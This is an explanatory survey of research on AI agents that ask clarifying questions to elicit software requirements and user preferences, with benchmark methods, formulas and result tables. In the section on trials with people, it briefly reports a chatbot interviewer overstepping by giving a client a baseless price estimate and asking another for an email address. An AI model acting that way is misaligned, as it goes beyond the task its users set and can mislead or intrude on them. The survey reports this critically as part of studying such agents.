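# How AI agents find out what people want through repeated dialogue

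## Requirements, specifications and why agents have to ask

Requirements elicitation means finding out what people need from a piece of work, both before and while it is made. Software engineers have long done this through interviews, workshops, questionnaires and prototypes. AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser) now need to do it too, because the people who give them tasks rarely write down every requirement. An agent can fill the gaps by guessing or asking.

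Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, an essay on why software is hard to build, argued that specifying, designing and testing the idea of a program is harder than writing it out as code. The hardest part, he wrote, is "deciding precisely what to build", and no other mistake is harder to correct later. Agents now write a great deal of code, the part Brooks thought easier. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *REQELICITGYM*, a test environment for AI interviewers, argue that the bottleneck in automated software development is therefore moving from correct code to complete requirements. They assume this rather than measure it, but it is plausible. Research on how to engineer agents themselves has rarely dealt with requirements. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers and found 26 that contribute to requirements work, fewer than for any other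 stage of development.

### One request and its gaps

Jin and colleagues give an example of a first request a client might make: "I want a website that allows me to search for stocks and generate reports".

The client is a stakeholder, and so is anyone else whose needs the site must meet, such as the colleagues who will read the reports. A requirement is a condition that the finished work must satisfy. The client's sentence contains two stated requirements, searching and reporting. Anything else the client has in mind, or would recognise on hearing it, is an implicit requirement. Professionals use the word more loosely. *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) lists three senses: a need that a stakeholder perceives, a property that a system shall have, and a document recording either. It is useful to distinguish the need from the document, since most problems arise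 when the two don't match.

Two fuller versions of what looks like the same website show how much the short request leaves open. One is an instruction in *WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a set of 101 website-building tasks from which Jin and colleagues derived their own scenarios. The short request almost certainly came from this instruction. The other version is from *WebUIProof* (2026), a later benchmark that reused the *WebGen-Bench* tasks.

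| Left open by the short request | Full instruction (*WebGen-Bench*) | Structured specification (*WebUIProof*) |
|---|---|---|
| How people search | By stock code or name | A selector for choosing a company |
| What a report contains | Basic stock information, market trends, financial data "and more" | Sections that the user ticks, such as an overview and financials |
| How the report comes out | In a format the user selects | As a file, through a download button |
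| Which charts appear | Nothing | Line graphs of price and volume, a pie chart of ownership |
| Colours | White background, navy components | White background, navy text and buttons |
| Where prices come from | Nothing | "Live" prices, with no source |

Even the right-hand column has nothing on which exchanges to cover or what to show when figures are missing.

A specification is a written account of the requirements that an agent works from. It can be long, orderly and easy to test even if nobody wanted what is in it. The specification in *WebUIProof* has a description of the site, a list of page elements and a set of tests, and it is far more precise than anything the client wrote. *WebUIProof* got the extra detail by having a language model, DeepSeek R1, build a page from each instruction and then having a browsing agent study the page and describe what it found. No client requested the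 ownership chart, which is in the specification because DeepSeek R1 put it on the page. Some entries read like guesswork, such as "Button likely for downloading the current or customized report".

An acceptance test checks whether finished work meets a requirement. For the stock site, one test is to click the download button and see whether a file arrives that matches the data on the page. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a reference guide to software engineering, gives the general form: for input that looks like X, the software should produce results that look like Y. Lu and colleagues have a browsing agent run such tests, with at most 15 interactions for each, and answer yes, no or partial.

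To grade qualities that come in degrees, graders use a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often with levels or weights. Lu and colleagues, for example, ask a model to judge a site's appearance on four criteria (correct rendering, relevant content, a harmonious layout, and modern and attractive design) and give one grade from 1 to 5. A page with minor flaws and a functional but unremarkable layout gets a 3.

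### The elicitation loop

An agent that decides to find out more goes through roughly the following steps.

1. It reads the request and picks out the stated requirements, here searching and reporting.
2. It looks for gaps, by comparing the request with what it would have to know in order to build the site.
3. It asks a clarifying question, one meant to settle something missing or ambiguous ("Should people search by company name, by ticker code, or both?"). Or it shows a draft, perhaps a sample report with made-up figures, and sees what the person objects to.
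4. It records the answer in a form that someone could check. "Both" becomes "the search box accepts a company name or a ticker code".
5. It revises the specification, including any other part that the answer affects. If the client wants reports that compare companies, the search page must let people select more than one.
6. It stops or goes back to step 2, according to some stopping rule.

One pass, in which the agent shows a question or draft, the person responds and the agent revises, is a feedback round.

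*InteractWeb-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build websites in conversation, uses a prompt that requires the agent at every turn either to ask a single targeted question or to build, but not both. The agent may build when it has "sufficient information to make a confident technical decision". When it stops asking therefore depends on its own confidence, and an agent that is too sure of its guesses will stop too soon.

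The alternative is a single-shot specification, in which the person sends one message and there is no later exchange. This spares the person any interruption and may be enough for a small or conventional job. Writing a longer message helps less than one might expect. *Asuka-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents over several rounds of refinement, includes a two-paragraph request for a stock-analysis site. The client wants a composite score for each stock, a ranked leaderboard, radar charts, filters by industry, comparison of several stocks, a source and update time on market data, and notices where data are missing. The benchmark rightly classes this request as underspecified. The client never says which indicators go into the score or how much each one counts, and the leaderboard ranking depends on both.

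Human teams face the same choice. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* describes waterfall projects, in which the team expects to finish its requirements before design begins, and agile projects, in which the requirements change and grow until the end. Brooks favored iteration. In *No Silver Bullet*, he called "fundamentally wrong" the assumption behind much software purchasing that a client can specify a satisfactory system in advance, collect bids and have it built.

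### How an obedient agent can fail

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and it arises on a small scale even in a request for a website. Suppose an agent builds a site where visitors can search for stocks and generate reports, but fills it with invented share prices. The site matches the request, but no investor could use it. (The prompt in *InteractWeb-Bench* requires the agent to make up its data, which is sensible in an experiment.) Ge and colleagues give the example of a person asking an agent for a "concise explanation" of a piece of code. A programmer who is about to change the code needs to know how it works inside, while one who only calls it needs to know what it does. An explanation written for the wrong reader fails even if it is short and accurate, as the instruction asked.

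Better testing does not close this gap. A test derived from the specification can catch a broken search box, but it can't show that the specification itself departs from what the client needs. Brooks wrote in *No Silver Bullet* that even a perfect formal proof of correctness "can only establish that a program meets its specification". The tests in *WebGen-Bench* have this limit by design, because Lu and colleagues told the model that drafted them to leave out any function the instruction did not explicitly require. That is fair to the agents under test, but a site could pass every test and still lack something its owner expected.

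In requirements engineering, Glinz defines adequacy as the degree to which a requirement expresses what stakeholders truly desire and need. Engineers can judge adequacy only by asking the stakeholders or learning about their circumstances. This is one reason some theorists treat an instruction as evidence of a goal rather than as the goal itself.

An agent should ask when reasonable people would want different things and a wrong guess would be hard to undo. Many other gaps have a conventional answer that a capable model will usually guess. For example, if a request doesn't say whether a search box should take names or ticker codes, the agent can accept both without annoying users.

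### Who holds the missing requirement

What an agent should do about a gap depends on where the answer is.

Often the user knows a requirement but has not stated it. A client who has searched by ticker code for twenty years may not think to mention it. The agent can learn this by asking the right question, but thinking of that question is difficult.

In other cases the user does not know, but somebody could find out. The company that supplies the share prices may forbid customers to republish them in downloadable reports, and the client may never have read the licence. If the agent asks the client, it will get no answer or, worse, a confident guess. It does better to look for the answer in other sources related to the task. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* warns that many requirements are tacit or lie in information that nobody has yet collected, and it lists sources besides the stakeholders' own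 accounts: earlier versions of the system, records of their defects, the other systems it must connect to, standards and regulations, and observation of people at work.

Some wants have not formed yet. If an agent asks whether the reports should rank companies against each other, the client may have no view, make one up to be polite, and drop it on seeing the first ranking. Brooks thought this was normal. *No Silver Bullet* (1986) says "the client does not know what he wants" and usually does not know which questions need an answer either. It also asserts that no client, even with an engineer's help, can specify a modern software product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. Brooks's remedy was the rapid prototype, a rough version that performs the main functions and ignores the exceptional cases, so that the client has something to react to. An agent that can produce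 a working draft in minutes makes prototyping far faster than it was in 1986.

The definitions are also hard to apply to unformed wants. Glinz allows that elicitation may include the "creation" of requirements, which fits these wants well. But he defines adequacy in the same glossary by what stakeholders "had actually in mind" when they stated the requirement. The client had nothing in mind on this point, so it is hard to say what would make a specification correct.

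An agent can seldom tell from the wording of a request which of these it is dealing with. For example, three clients might send the same request for the stock site, with no mention of a colour scheme. One wants navy and forgot to say so. Another works for a bank whose brand guide requires navy, but has never opened the guide. The third has no opinion until they see a bright green draft.

### Simulated users

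Experiments on elicitation need someone to answer the questions, but real people are expensive, they differ in ways that make comparisons harder, and they can't repeat an interview without being influenced by the first one. Jin and colleagues report that evaluations of requirements interviews had nonetheless relied largely on real people, and that the closest earlier study they found used student participants and covered only two software projects. Their own environment instead uses a simulated user (a language model that plays the stakeholder) and gives it a hidden list of requirements.

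Jin and colleagues had trained annotators rewrite each of the 101 *WebGen-Bench* instructions as a complete set of requirements, cut that down to a short opening request, and list what they had removed, about six items per website on average. The AI interviewer sees only the opening request. After each of its questions, a judging model decides whether the question touches a remaining item on the list. If it does, the simulated user receives that item along with the conversation so far and reveals it in a reply of one to three sentences. If not, the simulated user politely indicates that it has no preference. The simulated user never volunteers a requirement, so each one it reveals was drawn out by the interviewer's questions.

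This arrangement lets researchers run hundreds of interviews under the same conditions and count the requirements each model uncovers. Jin and colleagues also compared their simulated user with recordings of real interviews and found substantial agreement on when to disclose a requirement.

Because the list is written before the conversation starts, the simulated user always represents someone who knows the answer but has not said it. It cannot discover a clause in a licence or change its mind on seeing a draft. A real client who is asked about missing share prices may realise that the answer matters a lot, but a simulated user with no such item on its list will reply that it does not care. Results from such experiments are therefore good evidence about how well an agent draws out what people already know, but much weaker evidence about wants that form during the conversation.

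## Asking a person about their preferences instead of taking a prompt

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports the first clear comparison between a language model's questions and a prompt that the user writes alone. Some human participants described their preferences in a paragraph, while others answered a model's questions. Both groups had up to five minutes. The researchers then tested whether a model predicted a person's judgements better from the paragraph or from the questions and answers. They called the questioning method generative active task elicitation (GATE). The scores are outdated because the model they used, GPT-4, is now several generations old, but later work still builds on the design.

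### How GATE works

1. The model receives a short description of the domain and the conversation so far. Its instructions are to write the question whose answer will reveal the most beyond what it has already asked, and to keep the question "bite-sized" and free of jargon.
2. The person answers in as much detail as they like, and the model writes its next question. The stopping rule is a clock, which runs out after five minutes.
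3. The person judges a set of new cases. Separately, the model reads the transcript and gives, for each case, the probability that this person will say yes.

Li and colleagues tried three kinds of query. Open questions ask for a free answer, such as what hobbies a person has and why they enjoy them. Yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?", are easier to answer. With generated examples, the model invents a case, such as an article on fusion cuisine, and the person says whether they would want it. They also tried unrestricted conversation, but the model repeated itself or lost track of the task.

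The main baseline was a prompt written by the user. For news articles, two more baselines had people label real articles as interesting or not. One selected the articles at random, and the other selected them from across 15 clusters of similar articles.

Li and colleagues state the goal as keeping the following sum small:

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

Here s is the specification (a prompt, a set of labels or a transcript), and C(s) is the effort the person spends producing it. The person's real judgements are f, the model's predictions from s are f̂(s), and A is the distance between f and f̂(s). The weights α and β set how much effort a better prediction is worth. The experiment gives everyone five minutes, which keeps C(s) roughly constant, so it compares A.

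### What a question can uncover

In the researchers' example, a reader of online news writes a prompt saying they like science, particularly AI and outer space, and dislike finance. The prompt is reasonable but doesn't mention sport. Under GATE, the model asks the same reader whether they have hobbies they read about. The reader says they play tennis and read about it a lot, which they hadn't thought of while writing about science. When the model asks about other sports, the reader can't think of any. If the test article is ESPN's "Behind Serena's Killer Serve", a model with only the prompt has to guess whether the reader would be interested, while a model with the transcript can predict that they probably would be. It can also predict that they are less likely to be interested in an article on basketball.

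The real transcripts have moments similar to this invented example. In a task about which email addresses look valid, the model asked one participant about subdomains and special characters in the username. The participant wanted to allow subdomains and underscores but not plus signs, and few people would think to mention plus signs in a written prompt.

The same answer shows a limit of the method. GATE scores how well the model predicts the person's judgments, so a model can score well by reproducing the person's mistakes. Plus signs are common in real email addresses, and a sign-up form that followed this participant's rule against them would turn away real customers.

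### What the experiment found

The score for each case is the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scores 0.8 when the person says yes and 0.2 when the person says no. Li and colleagues tracked how far this score rose above the model's score with no information, minute by minute, and took the area under the curve. A method that learns quickly therefore scores higher than one that reaches the same level later.

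The experiment had 388 participants. Each used one method in one domain, which left between 19 and 31 people in each group.

| Domain | Test cases | Open questions against the user-written prompt |
|---|---|---|
| News articles the person would read | 16 articles | Significantly better, and better than both labelling methods |
| When it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread | 28 situations | No significant difference |
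| Which email addresses look valid | 54 addresses | Significantly better |

On the moral question, asking did not clearly beat the prompt. Yes-or-no questions scored higher, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. In the 2023 version of the paper, GATE methods were ahead of the prompt in 7 of 10 comparisons by area under the curve and in 6 of 10 by absolute score.

Part of GATE's advantage is speed. In the conference version of the same paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) also compare scores at the end of the five minutes and find GATE still generally ahead, but often not by a significant margin. They conclude that its questions produce good scores sooner, after which further questions add little. Someone with twenty minutes to work on a prompt might well close the gap, and the experiment can't rule that out.

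In the email task, the written prompts made predictions slightly worse than no information at all. This may be noise, but one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". The prompt was wrong about which addresses they would accept, because they were better at recognising a good address than at describing one.

Answers to questions can mislead a model too. The conference version reruns the old transcripts with a newer model, GPT-4o, making the predictions. Open questions still beat every baseline on news, but they lagged on email. One participant had said that an address need not contain a period after the @ sign, and GPT-4o took this to mean that the person would reject "user@domain.edu". (Li and colleagues put this down to a noisy answer. It looks more like a bad inference, since not requiring a period is different from forbidding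 one.)

Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so, especially with yes-or-no questions. People who wrote prompts also overestimated how well they had covered their preferences. On a seven-point scale, their average rating of that coverage fell from 5.3 to 3.9 on news after they saw the test articles, and from 5.4 to 4.8 on the moral question. This matters for any agent that relies on the user to say when a specification is complete.

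### Choosing the question by calculation

GATE lets the model choose which questions to ask, and it can choose poorly. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Mixtral, an open model, it predicted people's preferences about as well but tended to get stuck on one topic. After one participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral kept asking about it. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about articles on how running builds resilience in a post-apocalyptic scenario.

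Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, gave the choice to a statistical model. In their system, OPEN, GPT-4 first lists ten features of a news article that might matter to a reader, such as whether it discusses science. Each feature has an unknown weight, which is high if the reader likes that feature. An article's score is the sum of the weights of its features, and the chance that the reader prefers article a to article b is:

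P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of a − score of b))

If two options have equal scores, the person is equally likely to prefer either one. If one leads by 2, the chance that they prefer it is about 88%. OPEN keeps a probability distribution over all possible sets of weights rather than settling on one. The distribution starts out centred on zero and is wider for the features that GPT-4 ranked as more important.

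Every question asks the reader to choose between two options with two features each. For each possible question q, OPEN computes the expected information gain:

EIG(q) = H(θ) − expected H(θ after the answer to q)

The weights are θ, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose there were only two possibilities, equally likely: the reader is a science fan or a sports fan. That is one bit of uncertainty. If each kind of fan picks their own subject 90% of the time, then asking "science or sport?" moves the odds to 90:10 whichever answer comes back. About 0.47 bits remain, so the gain is 0.53. If both kinds of fan feel the same about politics and celebrity news, a question about those gains nothing, however natural it sounds. (The calculation ignores whether the answer would change what the agent goes on to do, which matters for deciding when to stop.)

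OPEN picks the question with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 puts the question into ordinary language and adds two sample articles. The reader chooses between them, and the system uses Bayes's rule to update its probability distribution over the reader's preferences.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with about 40 people per condition, on news articles only. After five minutes of questions, participants chose between two New York Times articles in each of 15 pairs. OPEN gained accuracy faster than the alternatives. Its questions worked better than the either-or questions GPT-4 generated unaided, and its statistical model made better predictions than GPT-4 from the same answers. The wording of the questions also mattered, since accuracy was much lower when participants saw the raw feature lists.

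When GPT-4 made the predictions, though, open questions worked far better than either-or questions, including those OPEN chose. Free answers seem to carry more information, but OPEN's statistical model can't process them. The test also suited OPEN, because its formula describes choices between two options, and the test asked people to choose between two articles.

No group in this study wrote a prompt, but Handa and colleagues asked people to rank the ten features by importance. The rankings predicted people's choices poorly. A person may know that they prefer science to politics but be unable to say by how much, which limits a written prompt as well as a ranking.

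Others have since developed the idea. *BED-LLM* (2025) also applies Bayesian experimental design to gathering information with language models. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang et al. (2025) reduce uncertainty by simulating answers a person has not yet given. They tried this on opinion polls and student assessment. *From Weights to Words* (2026) turns inferred preferences back into sentences people can read and edit. Its studies had about 450 participants for moral dilemmas and about as many for films.

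### Training a model to ask

GATE and OPEN use models that were not trained specifically to elicit preferences. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to do so. The questioner got an everyday task, such as advising someone on a job interview, and a simulated user answered its questions from a hidden persona. GPT-4, which could see the persona, wrote the "gold" response that a well-informed assistant would give. For each combination of task and persona, the researchers ran ten conversations of at most three questions and kept the one that made the gold response most probable. They trained the questioner on the conversations they kept, then repeated the process with the improved questioner. The dataset has 25,500 combinations.

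After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 72% of tasks. When other models played the user, the best results were 65% and 62%. A version trained only on the questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking more questions, so Andukuri and colleagues also had to train the model on the responses that followed the questions.

The gold responses are a weak point. One persona is an astrophysicist who receives letters from a stranger, and her gold response on job interviews includes advice to prepare for unexpected questions, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving". Training towards responses like this can reward a model for asking about personal details that are irrelevant to the task. Users might find such questions tiresome or intrusive, but the experiment had no real users.

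Later, *TO-GATE* (2025) trained models to summarise the answers as well as ask the questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trained a questioner to start with broad concepts and move on to details.

### Newer studies with real people

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full GATE comparison with real people, a current model and a group that only writes prompts. A repeat could favor either method, because newer models probably ask better questions but may also infer more from a short prompt.

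Research on longer interviews gives mixed evidence. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) used AI-led interviews to predict people's survey answers, with the encouraging result stated in its title. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) argues that interviews reveal people's traits rather than the policies they use to make decisions. For example, knowing that someone is careful with money may not be enough to predict which of two flats they would rent. The paper also cites work in which simulated people built from full personas predicted no better than ones built from demographics alone.

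In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) present a system that estimates how many reasonable readings a description such as "originality" allows, and uses the estimate to decide whether to ask the user or go ahead. They treat the result as one workable reading rather than the meaning the user had all along, which allows for preferences the user has not fully formed.

Clarifying questions also affect how people treat the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. All participants sent the same prewritten request, so the study did not test prompt writing. Half then answered two clarifying questions before the assistant replied. The researchers had prepared the replies in advance, and two out of every three broke one of the stated requirements. For example,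 a reply might suggest a smart lock that the person could install themselves, as they wished, but that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time reading the reply (55 seconds on average, against 81) and accepted more of the faulty replies unchanged (52% against 39%). They accepted more of the correct replies too (76% against 61%), so the questions seem to have made people less critical in general. People accepted more faulty replies when the error was in a part of the decision that a question had covered (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). An agent that has just asked about installation therefore has more reason to check the installation date, because the user is less likely to catch a mistake there.

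## AI interviewers for software requirements

Unlike someone choosing news articles, a software client has to describe something that doesn't exist yet, and the interviewer has to work out what a developer will need to know. Jin and colleagues built ReqElicitGym to measure how well language models conduct these interviews. The best of the seven models they tested drew out about a third of the simulated client's requirements. In small trials with people, reported coverage was over 70%. Differences in the prompts, the scoring and how respondents behave all contribute to that gap.

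### How ReqElicitGym scores an interview

ReqElicitGym's 101 opening requests average 22 words, while the complete versions contain about ten requirements each. The opening requests leave out 632 implicit requirements, which annotators sorted into three types of similar size: interaction (what visitors can do on the site), content (what the site shows) and visual style (how it looks).

At each turn, the model under test asks one question or ends the interview, which lasts at most 20 turns. The simulated user reveals a hidden item only when the judge model finds that the question touches on it. The judge also labels each question as a follow-up to something already mentioned or a probe for new information.

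Jin and colleagues use three measures. The elicitation rate is the share of hidden items that the interviewer uncovers:

elicitation rate = items uncovered / items hidden

The turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR) is a timing score, which rewards an interviewer for asking the useful questions early. Let hᵢ be 1 if question i uncovers a new item and 0 if it doesn't. For an interview of n questions about a site with K hidden items:

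TKQR = [sum of hᵢ / log₂(i + 1) for i = 1 to n] / [sum of 1 / log₂(i + 1) for i = 1 to the smaller of n and K]

In the timing score, a hit on the first question counts 1, on the second 0.63 and on the third 0.5. If the stock website has four hidden items and the interviewer asks four questions, hits on the first and third give 1.5 out of a possible 2.56, or 0.59. Hits on the third and fourth give only 0.36, although the elicitation rate is 0.5 in both cases. An interviewer that asks one good question and then stops gets a perfect 1, so the timing score is only meaningful alongside the elicitation rate.

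The effective strategy ratio (ESR) shows how often each kind of question works:

ESR = questions of that kind that uncover an item / all questions of that kind

### What seven models found out

Jin and colleagues ran every model twice, once having it write its question directly and once having it reason step by step first. Each cell below gives the direct result, then the result with reasoning.

| Model | Turns per interview | Elicitation rate | Timing score |
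|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 / 8.1 | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.09 / 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 / 5.9 | 0.08 / 0.07 | 0.19 / 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 / 6.9 | 0.11 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 / 5.7 | 0.32 / 0.19 | 0.35 / 0.41 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 / 5.5 | 0.19 / 0.20 | 0.33 / 0.55 |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 / 4.5 | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.33 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 / 4.5 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.22 / 0.25 |

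DeepSeek V3.2 did best, with an elicitation rate of 0.32, which means it found about two of the six hidden items on a typical site. The models tended to ask useful questions late, which lowered their timing scores. GPT-5.2 kept asking questions until it reached the limit in almost every interview but found only 13% of the items. Newer models have replaced all seven models tested and may well do better.

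Reasoning improved the timing of every model's questions, but it didn't reliably help them uncover more requirements. DeepSeek's interviews became half as long with reasoning, and its elicitation rate fell from 0.32 to 0.19. The rate fell because DeepSeek ended its interviews too soon, even though its individual questions were, if anything, slightly more productive than before.

No model uncovered more than about 1% of the style requirements, such as the navy components on the stock site. This is odd, because almost any client could answer a question about colours. Style makes up about a third of the hidden items, so an interviewer that never raises it can't score much above two-thirds. The failure probably lowers benchmark scores more than it would harm a real project, since a wrong colour is one of the easiest mistakes to fix once the client sees a draft.

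Results also varied by type of site, with an average elicitation rate of 0.27 for dashboards and 0.05 for online shops. Jin and colleagues suggest that dashboards have a clearer structure, which makes the gaps easier to notice.

The models asked far more probes than follow-ups, and the probes worked better. Without reasoning, 22% to 51% of probes uncovered something, compared with 4% to 29% of follow-ups. Reasoning raised both ratios for every model. These ratios are rough, however. The judge's instructions mention checking relevance only for probes, which may have led it to undercount successful follow-ups. Jin and colleagues also list only 437 questions for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, although 101 interviews of 20 turns should contain about 2,000.

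### Trials with people

In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) tested a chatbot interviewer in 33 interviews with people. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o with either a short or a long prompt. In the short prompt, which was three sentences long, they told the model to "bombard the stakeholder with questions", but to ask only one at a time, or two if they concerned the same topic. The long prompt added a five-step interview guide and instructions for avoiding common errors. They also fine-tuned an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on transcripts of interviews conducted by students, but dropped it after it lost track of the interviews' purpose and once switched language unexpectedly.

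The participants, mostly computer science students, read a description of a business and played the client. The business was either a hair and nail salon that needed software for appointments and staff schedules, or a company with three ski resorts that wanted a booking and management system. Korn and colleagues listed 8 requirements for the salon and 12 for the resorts, and checked each interview's summary against the list for that business. With the short prompt, the chatbot elicited 61% of the requirements fully and another 13% partly.

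Korn and colleagues also compared the chatbot's mistakes with those of human interviewers. Participants reviewed interviews for typical errors, such as leaving out necessary questions or asking very long ones. The human figures came from 18 interviews that Korn and colleagues selected from a larger earlier study, all conducted by students trained to avoid such mistakes. The chatbot made about as many mistakes overall, and it was better at asking clients to prioritise features and at summing up. The comparison is loose because the two sets of interviews had different raters and the humans were trainees rather than professional analysts. Korn and colleagues also don't report how many requirements a human interviewer would have elicited from the same clients, so it is hard to say whether 74% is good.

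The long prompt led to fewer mistakes but more generic questions. About 60% of the short prompt's questions built on the client's answers or added ideas to them, compared with 43% for the long prompt. For example, the chatbot asked a salon client whether they would like appointment reminders, loyalty programmes or feedback collection. Such suggestions can remind clients of something they need, but can also steer them towards features they would never have asked for. The chatbot also overstepped by giving one client a baseless price estimate and asking another for an email address to arrange a follow-up meeting.

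Many clients find speaking more natural than typing. Weerakoon, Mäkilä and colleagues (2026) tested two voice agents on five participants with backgrounds in software development, in *Building LLM-Based Voice Agents for Requirements Elicitation*. Each participant played a company representative with an idea for an app and spoke to each agent for about five minutes. On average, the agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini captured 77.5% of the eight requirements, while the one built on the open model Gemma 3 27B captured 35%. The Gemma agent kept opening its replies with "Hi there" and asked some participants for the same information more than once.

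Weerakoon and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how well each system's parts worked together, and they describe the trial as a pretest. The scoring may also have been generous, because a requirement counted as captured if the agent's own words conveyed it. An agent can therefore get credit for guessing what similar apps usually do. In one session about a laundromat app, the agent asked whether the client wanted to schedule wash times, track laundry or do something else. The client said "Everything", and the agent began listing areas to explore.

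### Tacit knowledge

Some of what clients know is tacit, meaning that they can't easily put it into words or wouldn't think to. For example, a salon owner may always leave a gap after one customer who tends to run late, without thinking of this as a rule. An interviewer who asks about scheduling rules won't hear about the gap, so the new booking system will let someone else book that time.

Human interviewers face this difficulty too. One way they get around it is to ask the client to walk through a task, because imagining each step brings up details that a direct question would miss. LLMREI's long prompt includes this technique, but it doesn't always work. When the chatbot asked one participant to describe a customer making a booking, the participant replied, "I'm not really sure, could you help me with that?" The chatbot then described the booking for the participant. That kept the interview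 moving, but the resulting requirements came from the chatbot.

Korn and colleagues, citing research by Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, note that ambiguity often misleads interviewers but sometimes helps to uncover tacit knowledge. For example, an interviewer might take "customer" to mean anyone who walks in, while the owner means people with an account. When the owner corrects the mistake, they state a distinction they had taken for granted.

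A human interviewer may also notice hesitation or a frown and ask again. Korn and colleagues point out that a text chatbot loses these cues. A voice agent may lose them too. Both voice agents in the 2026 trial converted speech to text before the language model processed it, so the model would not have received a doubtful tone of voice.

None of these experiments tests tacit knowledge directly. Every hidden requirement in ReqElicitGym is a written sentence, and LLMREI's participants also worked from a written description. Pasting that description into the chat would have given the chatbot all the requirements at once.

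### An interviewer guided by requirement types

Experienced analysts have a good idea of what clients tend to leave out, and they work through it rather than improvising the whole interview. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), much the same team that built ReqElicitGym, tried to give a model this kind of experience. *From Chat to Interview* presents their OntoAgent, an interviewer that follows an ontology, here a three-level tree of requirement types.

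1. Before any interviews, experts set the top level of the tree, which for websites is interaction, content and style. A language model then reads sample website descriptions and fills in the lower levels. Under interaction it might put search, and under search the filters and sorting rules. Each detail comes with a draft question.
2. When a request arrives, the agent ranks the branches by how relevant they seem. For the stock website, search and reports would come near the top.
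3. The agent picks the most promising detail that it hasn't yet covered, and the model words a question to suit the conversation.
4. After each answer, the agent marks the detail as wanted or rejected and ranks the remaining ones again.
5. If the client says that the site needs no login, the agent drops all its questions about logins. If several questions in a row under one heading find nothing, it asks whether the client has any other requirements of that type. If not, it drops the whole heading.
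6. The interview ends when no details remain or after 20 turns.

Jin and colleagues compared OntoAgent with other interviewers in ReqElicitGym. The strongest competitor was a model prompted to write a follow-up question based on the client's last answer and a description of a mistake interviewers typically make.

| Interviewer | Elicitation rate | Timing score | Elicitation rate, style only |
|---|---|---|---|
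| Free questioning | 0.13 | 0.09 | Below 0.01 |
| LLMREI, long prompt | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| LLMREI, short prompt | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Prompt based on interviewer mistakes | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| OntoAgent | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

OntoAgent uncovered about five times as much as free questioning. The two may not have used the same model, because OntoAgent ran on GPT-5.1 and the figures for free questioning are identical to those for GPT-5.2 in the first ReqElicitGym study. Adding the tree alone raised the elicitation rate from 0.13 to 0.41. Ranking the branches at the start raised it to 0.58, ranking them again after each answer to 0.64, and dropping rejected branches to 0.69. With six other models in place of GPT-5.1, OntoAgent scored between 0.55 and 0.68. DeepSeek V3.2, the best model in the first study, came last of the six. The choice of model seems to matter less when the model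 doesn't decide what to ask about.

Much of the improvement doesn't require an ontology. LLMREI's three-sentence prompt tripled the elicitation rate on its own, so the poor results in the first study reflect its interviewer prompt as well as the models. OntoAgent's lead over the prompt based on interviewer mistakes comes almost entirely from style requirements. OntoAgent scored 0.74 to that prompt's 0.70 on interaction requirements, and 0.64 to its 0.65 on content. Adding "ask about the site's appearance" to the other prompts might close much of the gap, but Jin and colleagues didn't try it.

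The test also favours OntoAgent. The top level of its tree consists of the same three types that ReqElicitGym uses to sort its hidden requirements. The rest of the tree comes from training examples in *WebGen-Bench*, whose test examples became the ReqElicitGym scenarios. Jin and colleagues kept the training and test examples apart, so OntoAgent hadn't been given the answers, but its tree was a good guide to the kinds of requirements that were missing. It would have less of an advantage with a client whose needs were unlike those of other websites. An ontology works much like a checklist, and a checklist is unlikely to include a need like the salon owner's gap after a late customer.

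LLMREI's short prompt elicited 74% of the requirements from role-playing students, counting partial ones, but only 39% in ReqElicitGym. The two tests used different requirements and ReqElicitGym gives no partial credit, but the gap is probably also due to people volunteering more information than the simulated user does. When the chatbot asked a ski resort client how many staff would use the system and what access they needed, the client replied with a long paragraph covering managers' access rights, stock information from the other resorts and the number of people in each department. ReqElicitGym's simulated user would have given one to three sentences about a single item.

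### How far to trust a simulated client

Jin and colleagues checked ReqElicitGym's simulated user and its judge against 33 recorded interviews about the salon and the ski resorts, with 555 interviewer turns in total. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

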